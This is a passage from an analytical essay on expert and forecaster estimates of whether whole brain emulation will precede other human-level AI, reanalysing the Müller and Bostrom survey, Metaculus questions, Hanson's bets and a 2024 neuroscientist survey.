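| TOP100 | The 100 most-cited living AI authors, according to Microsoft Academic Search | May 2013 | 29 of 100 | 29% |
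| Total | | | 170 of 549 | 31% |

People in the PT-AI group mostly did theoretical work and often doubted that progress in AI would be easy. Those in the AGI group were mostly technical researchers who wanted the field to return to its original goal of general intelligence. The Greek association admits only published researchers. Members of the TOP100 group also did mostly technical work and were older than the average academic.

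Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that supplied the first two groups, so people in those groups knew them. Müller and Bostrom assumed that most people in the other two groups did not, and thought this partly explained the lower response rates. Some people refused on principle, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI. The Oxford conferences of December 2012 shared the name "Winter Intelligence" with the January 2011 conference where Sandberg and Bostrom had run their poll, so some people may have answered both surveys.

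The 170 replies came from fewer than 170 people, because anyone who belonged to two groups received one form and Müller and Bostrom counted the answer once in each group.

### What people ticked

In Question 1, respondents could tick as many "research approaches that might contribute the most to the development of such HLMI" as they liked. The published percentages fit 169 replies better than 170, so one person probably skipped the question. The tick counts below are reconstructed from those percentages, assuming 169 replies.

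| Option | Share | Ticks |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% | 81 |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% | 71 |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42.0% | 71 |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% | 67 |
| Faster computing hardware | 37.3% | 63 |
| Large-scale datasets | 35.5% | 60 |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% | 59 |
| Other methods, currently completely unknown | 32.5% | 55 |
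| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% | 49 |
| Evolutionary algorithms or systems | 29.0% | 49 |
| Other methods, known to at least one investigator | 23.7% | 40 |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% | 36 |
| Algorithmic complexity theory | 20.7% | 35 |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% | 30 |
| Swarm intelligence | 13.6% | 23 |
| Robotics | 4.1% | 7 |
| Bayesian nets | 2.6% | 4 or 5 |

The shares add up to about 473%, so the average respondent ticked nearly five boxes. If the 30 people who chose "No method will ever contribute" ticked nothing else, the others ticked between five and six on average.

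Emulation tied for ninth place. More respondents expected a contribution from "algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience", which is close to neuromorphic AI. One respondent, Hiroshi Yamakawa of Fujitsu Laboratories, explained the difference in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. Yamakawa thought that emulation still needed several breakthroughs in measuring the brain, but that neuroscientists already knew the basic algorithms of more than half the brain regions involved in high-level cognition. Yamakawa expected them to work out the rest by 2019, and developers to build HLMI between 2017 and 2025 by applying the algorithms, without copying a whole brain.

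Other respondents had trouble fitting their views to the list. One wanted a box for machine learning in general instead of neural networks. Another expected a combination of logic, swarms and evolution, but did not consider this an "integrated cognitive architecture" and so left that box empty.

### Who ticked emulation

The only significant difference Müller and Bostrom found between the groups on this question was over emulation, which 0% of the TOP100 group and 46% of the AGI group chose. If the two groups had held the same opinion, a gap this wide would occur by chance only about once in a million surveys.

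They did not publish separate emulation figures for the other two groups, but the published percentages allow a reconstruction. In a group of 72, the only number of ticks that rounds to 46% is 33. TOP100 contributed none, so the remaining 16 ticks must have come from the 69 people in PT-AI and EETN, which is 23% of them. The overall figure is an average of these shares, weighted by how many people in each group happened to reply:

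(72 × 45.8% + 69 × 23.2% + 29 × 0%) / 170 = 28.8%

Across all groups, 49 of 170 respondents, or 28.8%, ticked brain emulation. The published figure is 29.0% because it divides by 169. The AGI group made up 20% of the people invited, 42% of those who replied, and 67% of those who ticked emulation. Without that group, 16 of 98 respondents ticked it, or about 16%.

| How the groups are combined | Share ticking emulation |
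|---|---|
| AGI group only | 46% |
| All replies, as published | 29% |
| Groups weighted by number of people invited | 24% |
| Each of the four groups given equal weight | 23% |
| All replies except the AGI group's | 16% |
| TOP100 group only | 0% |

The 24% and 23% figures are based on the assumption that PT-AI and EETN members were equally likely to tick emulation. None of these figures represents "AI experts" as a whole, because the four groups together are not a sample of any wider population. The published 29% gives most weight to the people keenest to answer, who were also the most interested in emulation.

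The raw data would show how the 16 ticks divide between the philosophers and the Greek researchers, and whether the people who ticked emulation also ticked neural networks. Müller and Bostrom said they would put the data on the PT-AI conference series website. An earlier PT-AI results page gives the percentages for each approach but doesn't divide them by group. By November 2026, PT-AI's *ai polls* page only referred readers to the paper. The figures of 33 and 16 therefore still have to be inferred from rounded percentages.

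The 0% is also less exact than it looks. Suppose that a share q of all such highly cited researchers would tick emulation. The chance that nobody does in a random sample of 29 is

(1 − q)^29.

If about 10% of the most-cited researchers favoured emulation, the chance that a random sample of 29 would include none of them is 5%. If about 12% did, the chance is 2.5%. So even if the 29 respondents were a random sample, up to about a tenth of the most-cited researchers could have favoured emulation without any of them appearing in the results. For the AGI group, the 95% confidence interval for the share favouring emulation runs from about 35% to 57%. Sampling error is far too small to explain the gap between the groups, though replies from the other 71 members of TOP100 might have narrowed it.

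Familiarity may explain part of the gap. Like the respondents in 2011, many people at the Oxford conferences had probably thought about emulation before. A senior researcher in another part of AI might never have heard the term and could have skipped it without rejecting the idea. The form had no "don't know" option for individual approaches, so an empty box could mean either unfamiliarity or rejection.

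### A warm-up question

Müller and Bostrom included question 1 mainly to improve the answers to question 2, which asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that HLMI would exist. They wanted respondents to think about what building HLMI would involve before giving dates. They described the list of approaches as an "eclectic mix" from many sources and said that the particular options did not matter much.

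Müller and Bostrom also checked whether people who favoured different approaches gave different dates. For example, someone who thinks that an AI needs a body might expect a longer wait. They found no relevant correlations, which gives no support to the idea that people selected emulation out of general optimism about AI. The AGI group gave the earliest median date for an even chance of HLMI, 2040, and also selected emulation most often, but individuals who selected emulation apparently did not tend to give earlier dates.

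Nobody can tell whether question 1 worked as a warm-up. All the questions were on one web page, so respondents could read or answer them in any order, and there was no comparison group that gave dates without seeing question 1. Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning (training by reward), complained in remarks collected by PT-AI that the questions "invite us not to think carefully". He was mostly objecting to a later question about whether HLMI would be good or bad for humanity, but some answers to question 1 also look hasty. Thirty people ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", yet only seven clicked "never" when asked for the year with a 50% chance of HLMI. So at least 23 of the 30 either left the date blank or gave a date for something they had said no method would help to produce.

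Some of them may have meant only that they were doubtful. Tom Ziemke, a respondent who did not believe HLMI was possible, asked for one option for doubting that anyone would ever achieve it and another for being convinced that nobody would.

### Why 29% is not the chance that emulation comes first

Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches "might contribute the most", which is different from asking which route will arrive first. "Might" covers approaches that a respondent considers possible but unlikely, and "contribute" also covers research that only helps another route succeed. Respondents could tick several boxes, so "the most" does not identify a single approach.

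The 25% from the 2011 poll and the 29% from this survey measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show a consistent level of support. The 2011 votes put some limits on the group's average probability for emulation, but the ticks in this survey don't. Someone could tick emulation and give it a 1% chance of coming first, or leave it unticked and give it 20%.

Emulation received 49 of the roughly 770 ticks for approaches, or 6%, but this share depends on how finely the list divides each route. Suppose that 90 of 100 respondents are certain that machine learning will come first, and each ticks neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets. The other 10 are certain that emulation will come first and tick only that. The group's average probability for emulation is 10%, but emulation gets only 10 of 280 ticks, or 3.6%. If those 10 also ticked hardware, which emulation needs too,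 its share would fall further even though no one's beliefs had changed.

Two comments that PT-AI published show what the question failed to capture. One respondent wrote that HLMI might come from reverse engineering the human brain or from invention, was unsure which would succeed, and thought the two might complement each other, so they could have ticked almost any box on the list. Another would have preferred to give the most probable "scenario" for reaching HLMI, made up of the listed approaches and the major breakthroughs in order of date. Such answers would have been harder to tabulate, but they would have shown which route each respondent expected to reach HLMI first.

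### What later writers took from the survey

The survey became well known, and readers have downloaded Müller and Bostrom's paper more than 36,000 times from PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers. But later writers mostly cite its predicted dates for human-level AI. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse*, a paper on global catastrophes, cites only its estimate of a roughly 50% chance that AI will be able to do most human tasks by 2040–2050.

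AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* describes all four groups and lists their dates but doesn't mention the question on approaches. Its table also gives TOP100 the same dates as the combined sample: 2022, 2040 and 2075. The paper gives 2024, 2050 and 2070 for TOP100, so readers who relied on the summary would think the most-cited researchers expected an even chance of HLMI ten years earlier than they did. AI Impacts later helped to run a new survey, described in *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), which again asked about "high-level machine intelligence", but only machine learning researchers took part. They can be a good source of opinion on machine learning, but they are poorly placed to compare it with emulation.

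The emulation figures reappeared in 2014, in a post by KatjaGrace for the online reading group on Bostrom's book. The post quotes the question correctly and says that respondents could select several approaches, but it gives the 0% and the 46% under a heading about which routes to human-level AI people think are "most likely". A reader who remembers the heading and the two numbers will conclude that nearly half of one group expected emulation to come first. The post also leaves out the 29%, so it gives no indication of what the 69 people in the other two groups thought.

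Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, made the criticism most relevant to the emulation figures, though the paper does not mention them. Walsh pointed out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts and that 72 came from the AGI conferences, where people might be expected to think HLMI was near. When Walsh put the same question about dates to 200 authors from two major AI conferences, their median date for an even chance of HLMI was 2061, compared with 2040 in the earlier survey. Readers of a news article about AI, most of them presumably not experts, gave 2039.

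This suggests that the choice of respondents made the dates earlier, although it can't be the whole explanation, because even the TOP100 group gave a median date of 2050. The choice of respondents mattered much more for emulation. The AGI and TOP100 medians were only ten years apart, but nearly half of the AGI group ticked emulation and nobody in the TOP100 group did.

More recent writing about emulation has largely returned to engineering estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that forecasters now concentrate on deep learning, and discusses emulation as an alternative route with different bottlenecks. It cites the 2008 roadmap for a 50% chance of emulation by 2064, the same date as the conditional estimate from Sandberg's 2014 model.

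### The ranking in hindsight

The leading AI systems of 2026 are artificial neural networks that developers train on very large datasets with very fast hardware. All three were on the survey's list, and they came fourth, fifth and sixth, behind cognitive science, integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms from neuroscience. About 60% of respondents did not tick neural networks, although they could tick as many options as they liked. At most 60 people, or 36%, ticked all three, and the true number may be much smaller.

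Cognitive science led neural networks by 14 ticks, which could be due to chance, so the exact order should not be given much weight. The question was also about what would contribute to HLMI, so strictly the answers can't be checked until HLMI is built. Cognitive science arguably deserves some credit for neural networks too, since psychologists helped develop them. Still, no other approach on the list now looks like a serious rival to neural networks, and the respondents as a group did not predict this. There is no sign that the most-cited researchers did better, but with only 29 of them, a difference from the rest would have to be around 20 percentage points to be statistically significant.

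Emulation has contributed little so far. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on its goals, and that the total is probably no more than 5,000 even with researchers in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software. The TOP100 group's 0% has therefore been much more accurate to date than the AGI group's 46%. But this is weak evidence that the TOP100 researchers had foresight, because they did not single out neural networks either, and some may have left the emulation box empty because they didn't know what it meant.

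## The Metaculus forecasting question, open since 2016

Since 6 November 2016, the forecasting website Metaculus has asked for the probability that emulation comes first, in *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* (2016). None of the surveys from 2006 to 2013 asked for this probability. The Metaculus forecast stood at 1.3% in October 2025, with 434 forecasters.

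Anyone with a Metaculus account can answer, and nobody checks whether they know any neuroscience. Forecasters can change their answer at any time and earn points for accuracy, whereas the invited experts in the earlier surveys answered once and faced no penalty for being wrong. Forecasters also see the crowd's current figure when they enter their own, so their answers are not independent.

### The book behind the question

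According to its background text, the question started from Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em*, which describes an economy run by emulated people, or "ems". The book is mainly about what would happen if cheap ems were the next great social change. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson claimed less expertise on how likely that change is than on its consequences. But the book's premise depends on ems coming before other AI, and Hanson gave two reasons why they would.

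The first is that AI progress is slow. Hanson informally asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfield had come towards human-level ability in the past twenty years, and they typically said 5–10% of the way. Overcoming Bias' *Researcher Returns Diminish* therefore estimates that a typical subfield would take 200 to 400 years in total (20/0.10 to 20/0.05), and AI as a whole longer. Hanson guessed that emulation would take about a century, but thought it would come first even if it took much longer.

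Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, objected in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) that Hanson applied a double standard. Hanson had set aside published surveys of AI researchers, who generally expected human-level AI within 50 years, and relied on conversations instead. Yet as far as Alexander could tell, Hanson had not asked a single neuroscientist when emulation would be possible.

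The blogger Peter McCluskey was more sympathetic to Hanson's method of asking experts about past progress in Bayesian Investor's *AGI Timelines* (2016). The method gives an "outside view", an estimate from the track record, which forecasters tend to neglect. But McCluskey noted that Hanson's experts disagreed on whether progress was steady, speeding up or slowing down. He also thought the typical subfield may be the wrong one to look at. AI needs most subfields if they are separate tasks, such as vision and language, but if they are rival methods, one success can make the others obsolete, and only the fastest matters. McCluskey gave Hanson about a 15% chance of being basically right about the timing of other AI. The later spread of neural networks across vision, language and much else supports his doubt about the typical subfield.

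Hanson expected extra money to help only a little, because research progress seems to grow with something like the square root of the number of researchers. Even so, a boom that increased the number of researchers a hundredfold would speed progress up tenfold and shorten the estimate of two to four centuries to 20–40 years.

### Copying without understanding

Hanson's second reason is that emulation needs no theory of how the mind works. This is the software-porting argument of 1994, which Hanson repeated in the Scientific American interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*. Hanson also argued that adapting systems with a lot of accumulated detail, such as bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes, usually takes less work than designing replacements. The human mind is among the most intricate of these systems, and the world economy has grown up around its peculiarities. An em would inherit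 both the mind's detail and its fit with the economy, which the designers of other AI would have to recreate.

Alexander replied that engineers rarely succeed by copying biology. They built cars, for example, without imitating muscle. Attempts to simulate a nematode, a worm with very few neurons, had mostly failed by 2016.

One reader in the comments on Overcoming Bias traced the disagreement to how many types of parts the brain has. If it has an enormous number of parts but only a few types, copying could be quick, because most of the design would lie in the arrangement, which a scan can record. If every region has its own special machinery, researchers will have to work out each piece separately. Another reader argued, much as Christiano had, that anyone who knows which details a model can leave out already understands enough to help build other AI. AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation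 arrive before other forms of AGI* also concludes that neuromorphic AI will probably arrive before emulation.

### Hanson's odds

Hanson has given several numbers, mostly for other questions. In the book, he expected the analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if its key assumptions held. Overcoming Bias' *Why Age of Em Will Happen* gives the figure without those assumptions as at least 5%, although Slate Star Codex quotes it as 10%.

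In the same post, from about 2019, Hanson raised the 5% to 80% and offered to bet at even odds. The bet would start only once ems were as cheap as a typical human worker, and Hanson would win if they then earned more than an agreed share of world income and the book proved a useful guide to that world. Hanson expected ems to take back jobs that people had already lost to computers. Because the bet applies only after cheap ems exist, someone could accept the 80% and still think that another kind of human-level AI will arrive first.

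A $3,000 bet between Hanson and Joshua Fox comes closer. Hanson wins if, when human-level machines first control more computing power than ordinary people do, most of that power belongs to AI derived from emulations. He accepted even odds, which implies a probability of about 50% or more. But he could lose even if emulation arrives first, because it could remain expensive and a cheaper kind of AI could overtake it.

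Since 2023 Hanson has kept the ranking but has not given a new probability for it. In a 2023 post, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes and disputes, he predicted an economy dominated by AI, perhaps as emulations, "but perhaps also in more alien forms". AISafety.info reports that in 2024 he still expected ems before other forms of cheap human-level AI. Hanson (2026) was still presenting the scenario to audiences in *The Age of EM*.

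Hanson also bet Matthew Barnett that brain emulations would come before de novo AI, and in autumn 2024 the 71 forecasters on Barnett's question *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett* gave Hanson a 3% chance. They had some reason to discount Hanson's judgement of AI progress, since the same page showed a 1% chance of him winning another bet, that the GPT language models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025.

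### What would count as a win

The first-arrival question resolves as "yes" only if somebody creates a "viable (functioning, lasting, sane, etc.)" emulated human before any other human-level digital intelligence exists. The emulation must directly simulate the connectome, the map of a brain's neurons and their connections, with as much further physical detail as proves necessary. Metaculus doesn't specify whether it must reproduce a particular person.

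A rival to emulation has to equal or surpass "most or all core human cognitive capabilities". It doesn't have to be lasting or sane, and "most" is a much lower bar than "all". The rules don't specify a test, so someone who reads "most" generously could argue that existing AI systems already qualify. If Metaculus agreed, the question would immediately resolve as "no", whatever happened later with emulation.

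The requirement that an emulation last also excludes some early successes. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, experts expect human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest, but they generally mean simulating a brain for a few seconds, which would not meet the requirement.

Neuromorphic AI would normally count as a rival to brain emulation. In the Fox bet it could count for either side, because the judge has to decide whether the winning AI is closer to an emulation of one particular brain or to the general algorithms in AI journals. If a system copied most of the brain's circuitry but no individual's connections, Hanson might win the bet and the Metaculus question might still resolve "no".

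### The 2060 cut-off

Since the October 2018 edit, the question resolves as "ambiguous" rather than "no" if neither a brain emulation nor a rival form of human-level AI exists before 2060. Success in 2060 or later therefore has no effect on the forecast.

This excludes the future that Hanson considered most likely. His central estimates put one technology a century after 2016 and the other two to four centuries after, so neither would exist by 2060 and the question inspired by the book would have no answer.

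The table compares two imaginary forecasters, one who largely agrees with Hanson and one who expects human-level AI soon.

| | Agrees with Hanson | Expects AI soon |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation first, before 2060 | 1% | 1% |
| Other AI first, before 2060 | 9% | 94% |
| Nothing by 2060, then emulation first | 72% | 1% |
| Nothing by 2060, then other AI first or no success | 18% | 4% |
| **Chance that emulation is ever first** | **73%** | **2%** |
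| **Correct answer before the 2018 edit** | **1%** | **1%** |
| **Correct answer since the edit** | **10%** | **1.1%** |

Under the original rules, these two people would have given the same answer despite disagreeing about almost everything. Under the edited rules, their answers are 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, and 1/(1 + 94), or 1.1%, but these figures still don't show most of their disagreement. A cut-off always disadvantages the slower technology, so a low forecast here does not show that emulation would lose a race that lasted into the next century.

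The cut-off hardly matters for people who are confident that AI will arrive before 2060. The probability they would give without a cut-off can't be much higher than their answer, because they see little chance that the outcome will still be undecided by then.

### The forecast beside its neighbours

In autumn 2024 the forecast appeared as 2% in a list of related questions beside Anthony's question about how much computing power it will take to match human mental ability. Metaculus showed 1.5% from 429 forecasters in December 2024, with a range of 1% to 3%, and 1.3% from 434 by September 2025. These lists often round to whole numbers, so the 2% could already have been 1.5%, and the figures do not establish a steady fall. Only five people joined in the ten months or so to October 2025, so most of the forecast comes from people who joined earlier, some of them perhaps before the rules changed.

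Other questions on the site give similar answers about the order and add some information about the gap.

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will emulation be the first route to human-level AI? | 1.3% | 434 | October 2025 |
| Will mind uploading happen before AGI? | 1% | 89 | November 2025 |
| Will it have happened five years after AGI? | 1% | 76 | November 2025 |
| When will somebody fully emulate a human brain? | November 2073 | 173 | October 2025 |

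The third row comes from *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (Aldred, 2024). Those forecasters expect emulation to come after other human-level AI, and not soon after. This fits the estimate in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* that, even with help from advanced AI, the tests on mice would take months, and so would preparing, slicing and scanning a human brain.

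November 2073 falls after the 2060 cut-off, but the forecast is very wide. In September 2025, Metaculus (2019) showed a middle estimate of March 2073 and a range from December 2041 to 2204. If that range covers the middle half of the forecast, as ranges on the site usually do, the chance of a full emulation before 2060 is between 25% and 50%. The chance that an emulation arrives by then and comes first is at most 1.3%. Together, the two forecasts imply that if an emulation arrives by 2060, there is roughly a 95% or greater chance that another AI will have reached human level first. This is only a rough check because the two questions have different forecasters, but it suggests that the crowd's low number reflects confidence in other kinds of AI more than doubt about emulation.

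A small play-money market supports the same conclusion. Traders on *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053* gave emulation a 38% chance if no other human-level AI comes first. Very few people took part, so the exact figure is unreliable. But if it were right, a forecaster would need to see only about a 3% chance that no other human-level AI arrives before 2053 to reach 1.3% on the first-arrival question.

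Computing power is one reason to expect human-level AI before brain emulation. The 122 forecasters on Anthony's question gave a middle estimate of 1.6 × 10^17 operations per second for replicating human mental ability. The 2008 roadmap's middle estimate for emulation, 10^22, is about 60,000 times higher. If both estimates are right, developers will have enough hardware for human-level AI long before they can run a detailed emulation.

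### Reading a forecast near 1%

Points do little to make the forecast precise. Metaculus averaged them over the lifetime of the question and told users to predict early, which rewards people for entering a forecast but gives them no strong reason to refine it later. Forecasters won't learn their final scores until the question resolves, which could take until 2060, and they will get no score if it resolves as ambiguous.

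The scoring rule is also very forgiving of small errors at this end of the scale. Metaculus uses logarithmic scores, in which a forecaster who gave probability q to what actually happened gets ln(q), up to a scaling factor. Suppose that someone believes the chance is 1% but posts 2%. The expected loss is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.02) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.98) = 0.003.

A forecaster who posts 60% while believing 50% lowers their expected score by about 0.020, more than six times the loss from posting 2% while believing 1%. Forecasters therefore have very little to gain from working out whether the right answer is 1% or 2%, even though emulation is twice as likely to come first at 2%.

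Mistakes in applying the rules matter more when the forecast is this low. If someone sees a 0.5% chance that emulation comes first, and another 0.5% chance that Metaculus wrongly accepts a brain-inspired AI as an emulation, the sensible forecast is 1%, but half of that is the chance of a mistake. Small differences in wording could also explain why Hanson's bet with Barnett stood at 3% when the first-arrival question stood at about 2%.

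Larger errors lower the expected score much more. Someone who believed 10% but posted 1.3% would expect to lose about 0.12, nearly forty times the loss from confusing 1% with 2%. Forecasters who care about their scores therefore have a reason to post a higher probability if they think emulation has a serious chance before 2060, and few seem to have done so.

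## The 2024 survey of neuroscientists and the odds it implies

Between August and October 2024, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, Emil Kendziorra and Andrew McKenzie asked neuroscientists when somebody would emulate a human brain. *What are memories made of?* reports a median date of 2125 for a 50% chance, about fifty years later than the Metaculus estimate. The survey did not ask about AI, so it does not give a probability that emulation will come first. Combining the neuroscientists' dates with AI researchers' dates for human-level AI gives a probability of about 9% with one wording of the AI question and 45% with another.

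### Who answered

The survey had 28 questions, mostly about how brains store long-term memories, and went to two groups. The "engram experts" had published on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain. The others were listed in the 2022 to 2024 abstract booklets of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

| Group | Working addresses | Replies | Response rate | Finished the survey | Payment |
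|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engram experts | 273 | 33 | 12.1% | 25 | $75 |
| COSYNE neuroscientists | 3,830 | 279 | 7.3% | 205 | $20 |
| Total | 4,103 | 312 | 7.6% | 230 | |

The questions about emulation timelines came in the fifth of six sections, so the estimates may come from few people beyond the 230 who finished. More than nine in ten of those invited did not reply, so non-response bias could be large. But invitees were told only that the survey was about the neuroscience of memory, so few can have signed up out of enthusiasm for emulation, and the payments probably brought in some who had no strong views on it. People who found the later questions silly could still have given up halfway. The researchers found no significant differences in age, education or publications between those who finished and those who stopped after the opening section, but the two groups may have had different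 opinions.

The researchers had an interest in the subject. Zeleznikow-Johnston, of Monash University in Melbourne, published a book in 2024 on "how and why we should abolish death". McKenzie works at Apex Neuroscience in Oregon, and Kendziorra at the European Biostasis Foundation in Switzerland. Biostasis means preserving people in the hope that later technology can revive them. The researchers' interest is most visible in their choice of questions, several of which are about what could be recovered from a perfectly preserved brain.

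The survey defined emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causal structure so closely that its behaviour is indistinguishable from the original's. A model would not count if it only produced recognisable brain waves, or if it behaved like a person but not like a specific individual. But a single success would be enough, however slow or expensive it was to run.

### Sixty years from mouse to human

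These are the median years by which respondents were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that somebody would have emulated at least one member of each species:

| Species | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (a nematode worm) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The neuroscientists' date for a 50% chance of human emulation is sixty years later than their date for mouse emulation. Several people in the 2011 Oxford poll, by contrast, would have expected human-level machine intelligence within five years of an emulated mouse or monkey. The neuroscientists evidently expected much more work to remain after a mouse was emulated.

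The dates are approximate because respondents had to choose from a fixed list: every tenth year from 2025 to 2095, then 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never". Someone whose estimate was 2112 or 2135 would have rounded it to 2125, and anyone who expected emulation in 2400 had to choose between 2200 and "Never".

Only 10.3% of respondents gave human brain emulation less than a 10% chance of ever being achieved. Respondents were less sure about making an emulation from a preserved brain. The researchers described a complete structural map of an animal's brain, with recordings of brain activity only from other members of its species. They then asked how likely it was that these data could, in theory, be used to build an emulation with the original animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median answer was 40%, rising to 62% if detailed recordings from the same animal's brain cells were also available.

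This 62% is hard to reconcile with the timeline. A complete map and recordings from the same brain are close to the best possible data, so someone who gives such data only a 62% chance of being enough should hesitate to be 90% confident of a human emulation by 2200. This may be partly because some respondents had other methods in mind, and the two medians may also come from different people. The free-text comments suggest that some answers were loose, since respondents questioned what counts as emulation and one described an answer as "wild speculation".

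### From two timelines to one probability

Emulation comes first if it arrives at a time when no other human-level AI exists. If the two arrival dates are independent, the chance of this is a sum over periods:

P(emulation first) = Σ P(emulation arrives in the period) × P(no other human-level AI yet).

The second factor falls during each period, so the calculation uses its average.

The neuroscientists' median estimates put the chance of brain emulation at 10% by 2075, 50% by 2125 and 90% by 2200. The calculation spreads the probability added in each period evenly over that period. The first period starts in 2045, the year by which the median respondent saw only a 10% chance of an emulated mouse. The calculation leaves out the remaining 10%, the chance that emulation comes after 2200 or never.

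The AI dates come from AI Impacts' October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report a 10% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Müller and Bostrom used the same term, but this survey defines it more strictly, requiring that unaided machines be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

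A simple curve fits both dates. If the chance that HLMI has not yet arrived halves every 24 years from 2023, then in year t it is

A(t) = 2^(−(t − 2023)/24).

This distribution reaches exactly 50% in 2047 and 10% within months of the published date. It is a special case of the gamma distributions that Grace and colleagues fitted to individual answers. Its values after 2047 are extrapolated.

| Period | Chance emulation arrives | Average chance of no HLMI yet | Product |
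|---|---|---|---|
| 2045–2075 | 10% | 35.4% | 3.5% |
| 2075–2125 | 40% | 11.8% | 4.7% |
| 2125–2200 | 40% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Total | | | 9.1% |

Together, the two surveys imply roughly a 9% chance that emulation comes first. More than a third of this comes from the one-in-ten chance the neuroscientists give to an emulation before 2075, because the AI researchers expect HLMI to have existed for decades by the time emulation becomes likely. Applying Metaculus's 2060 cut-off to the same inputs gives about 3%, compared with the site's own estimate of 1.3%.

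The definitions do not match perfectly. An emulation is a machine, so the AI researchers' dates in principle cover HLMI that is an emulation. HLMI must also outdo people at every task, including physical ones such as wiring a house, while a single slow emulation of one person is enough for emulation to count as achieved. AI that could do most cognitive work should arrive before HLMI, and using its date would lower the 9%.

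### All tasks or all jobs

AI Impacts also asked the researchers about the "full automation of labor", which it defined as the point when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The 774 who answered gave a 10% chance of this by 2037 and a 50% chance only by 2116, nearly seventy years after the corresponding date for HLMI.

The same kind of curve fits these dates too, with the remaining chance halving every 93 years.

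| Period | Chance emulation arrives | Average chance of no full automation yet | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2045–2075 | 10% | 76.1% | 7.6% |
| 2075–2125 | 40% | 56.7% | 22.7% |
| 2125–2200 | 40% | 35.8% | 14.3% |
| Total | | | 44.6% |

Emulation now has close to an even chance, although the emulation forecast has not changed. The two AI questions describe nearly the same event, since machines that can do every task should be able, or almost able, to do every job. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not know what causes it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a delay. But both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", so deployment can explain the gap only if many respondents ignored that instruction.

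The preceding questions are another possible cause. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Having just thought about the hardest job to automate, they may have given a later date. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

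The HLMI date is probably the better of the two for judging which route comes first, because full automation depends on the occupation that is hardest to automate and human-level AI in the ordinary sense does not. In another part of the survey, respondents estimated how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. The median projection from these estimates was 19 years, whereas Hanson had got an estimate of centuries from a similar question. The 19 years is close to the 24 for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation.

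Even the HLMI date depends on how the question is asked. Half the respondents gave the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, which AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities framing. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI arriving by given years. The 50% date was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second. If the curve keeps its shape, the chance that emulation comes first is about 5% using the first date and 16% using the second. The neuroscientists answered in the fixed-probabilities format, so 5% is the fairer comparison.

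### Newer dates for AI

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It sent 19,874 invitations and had a 10% response rate. The 50% date for HLMI had moved to 2042 and the one for full automation to 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the survey. The table shows the calculation for three waves of the survey, with the neuroscientists' dates kept fixed. For each wave, the remaining chance halves over the time between the survey and its 50% date.

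| Survey year | HLMI, 50% date | Emulation first | Full automation, 50% date | Emulation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 18% | 2164 | 56% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 9% | 2116 | 45% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 5% | 2098 | 38% |

The chance that emulation comes first, when calculated from the HLMI dates, fell by almost three-quarters in two years because AI researchers changed their forecasts for AI. The neuroscientists might have changed their dates too if anyone had surveyed them again.

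The 2024 answers are two years old, and the forecast dates for AI may still be too late. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it, though they did better than superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events. Portfolio reports that the AI Impacts survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues it sampled.

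A small poll in October 2026 suggests how far some opinion has moved. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, which would mean it arrived before brain emulation. Another 43.7% expected AGI within five years. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, a lower bar than HLMI.

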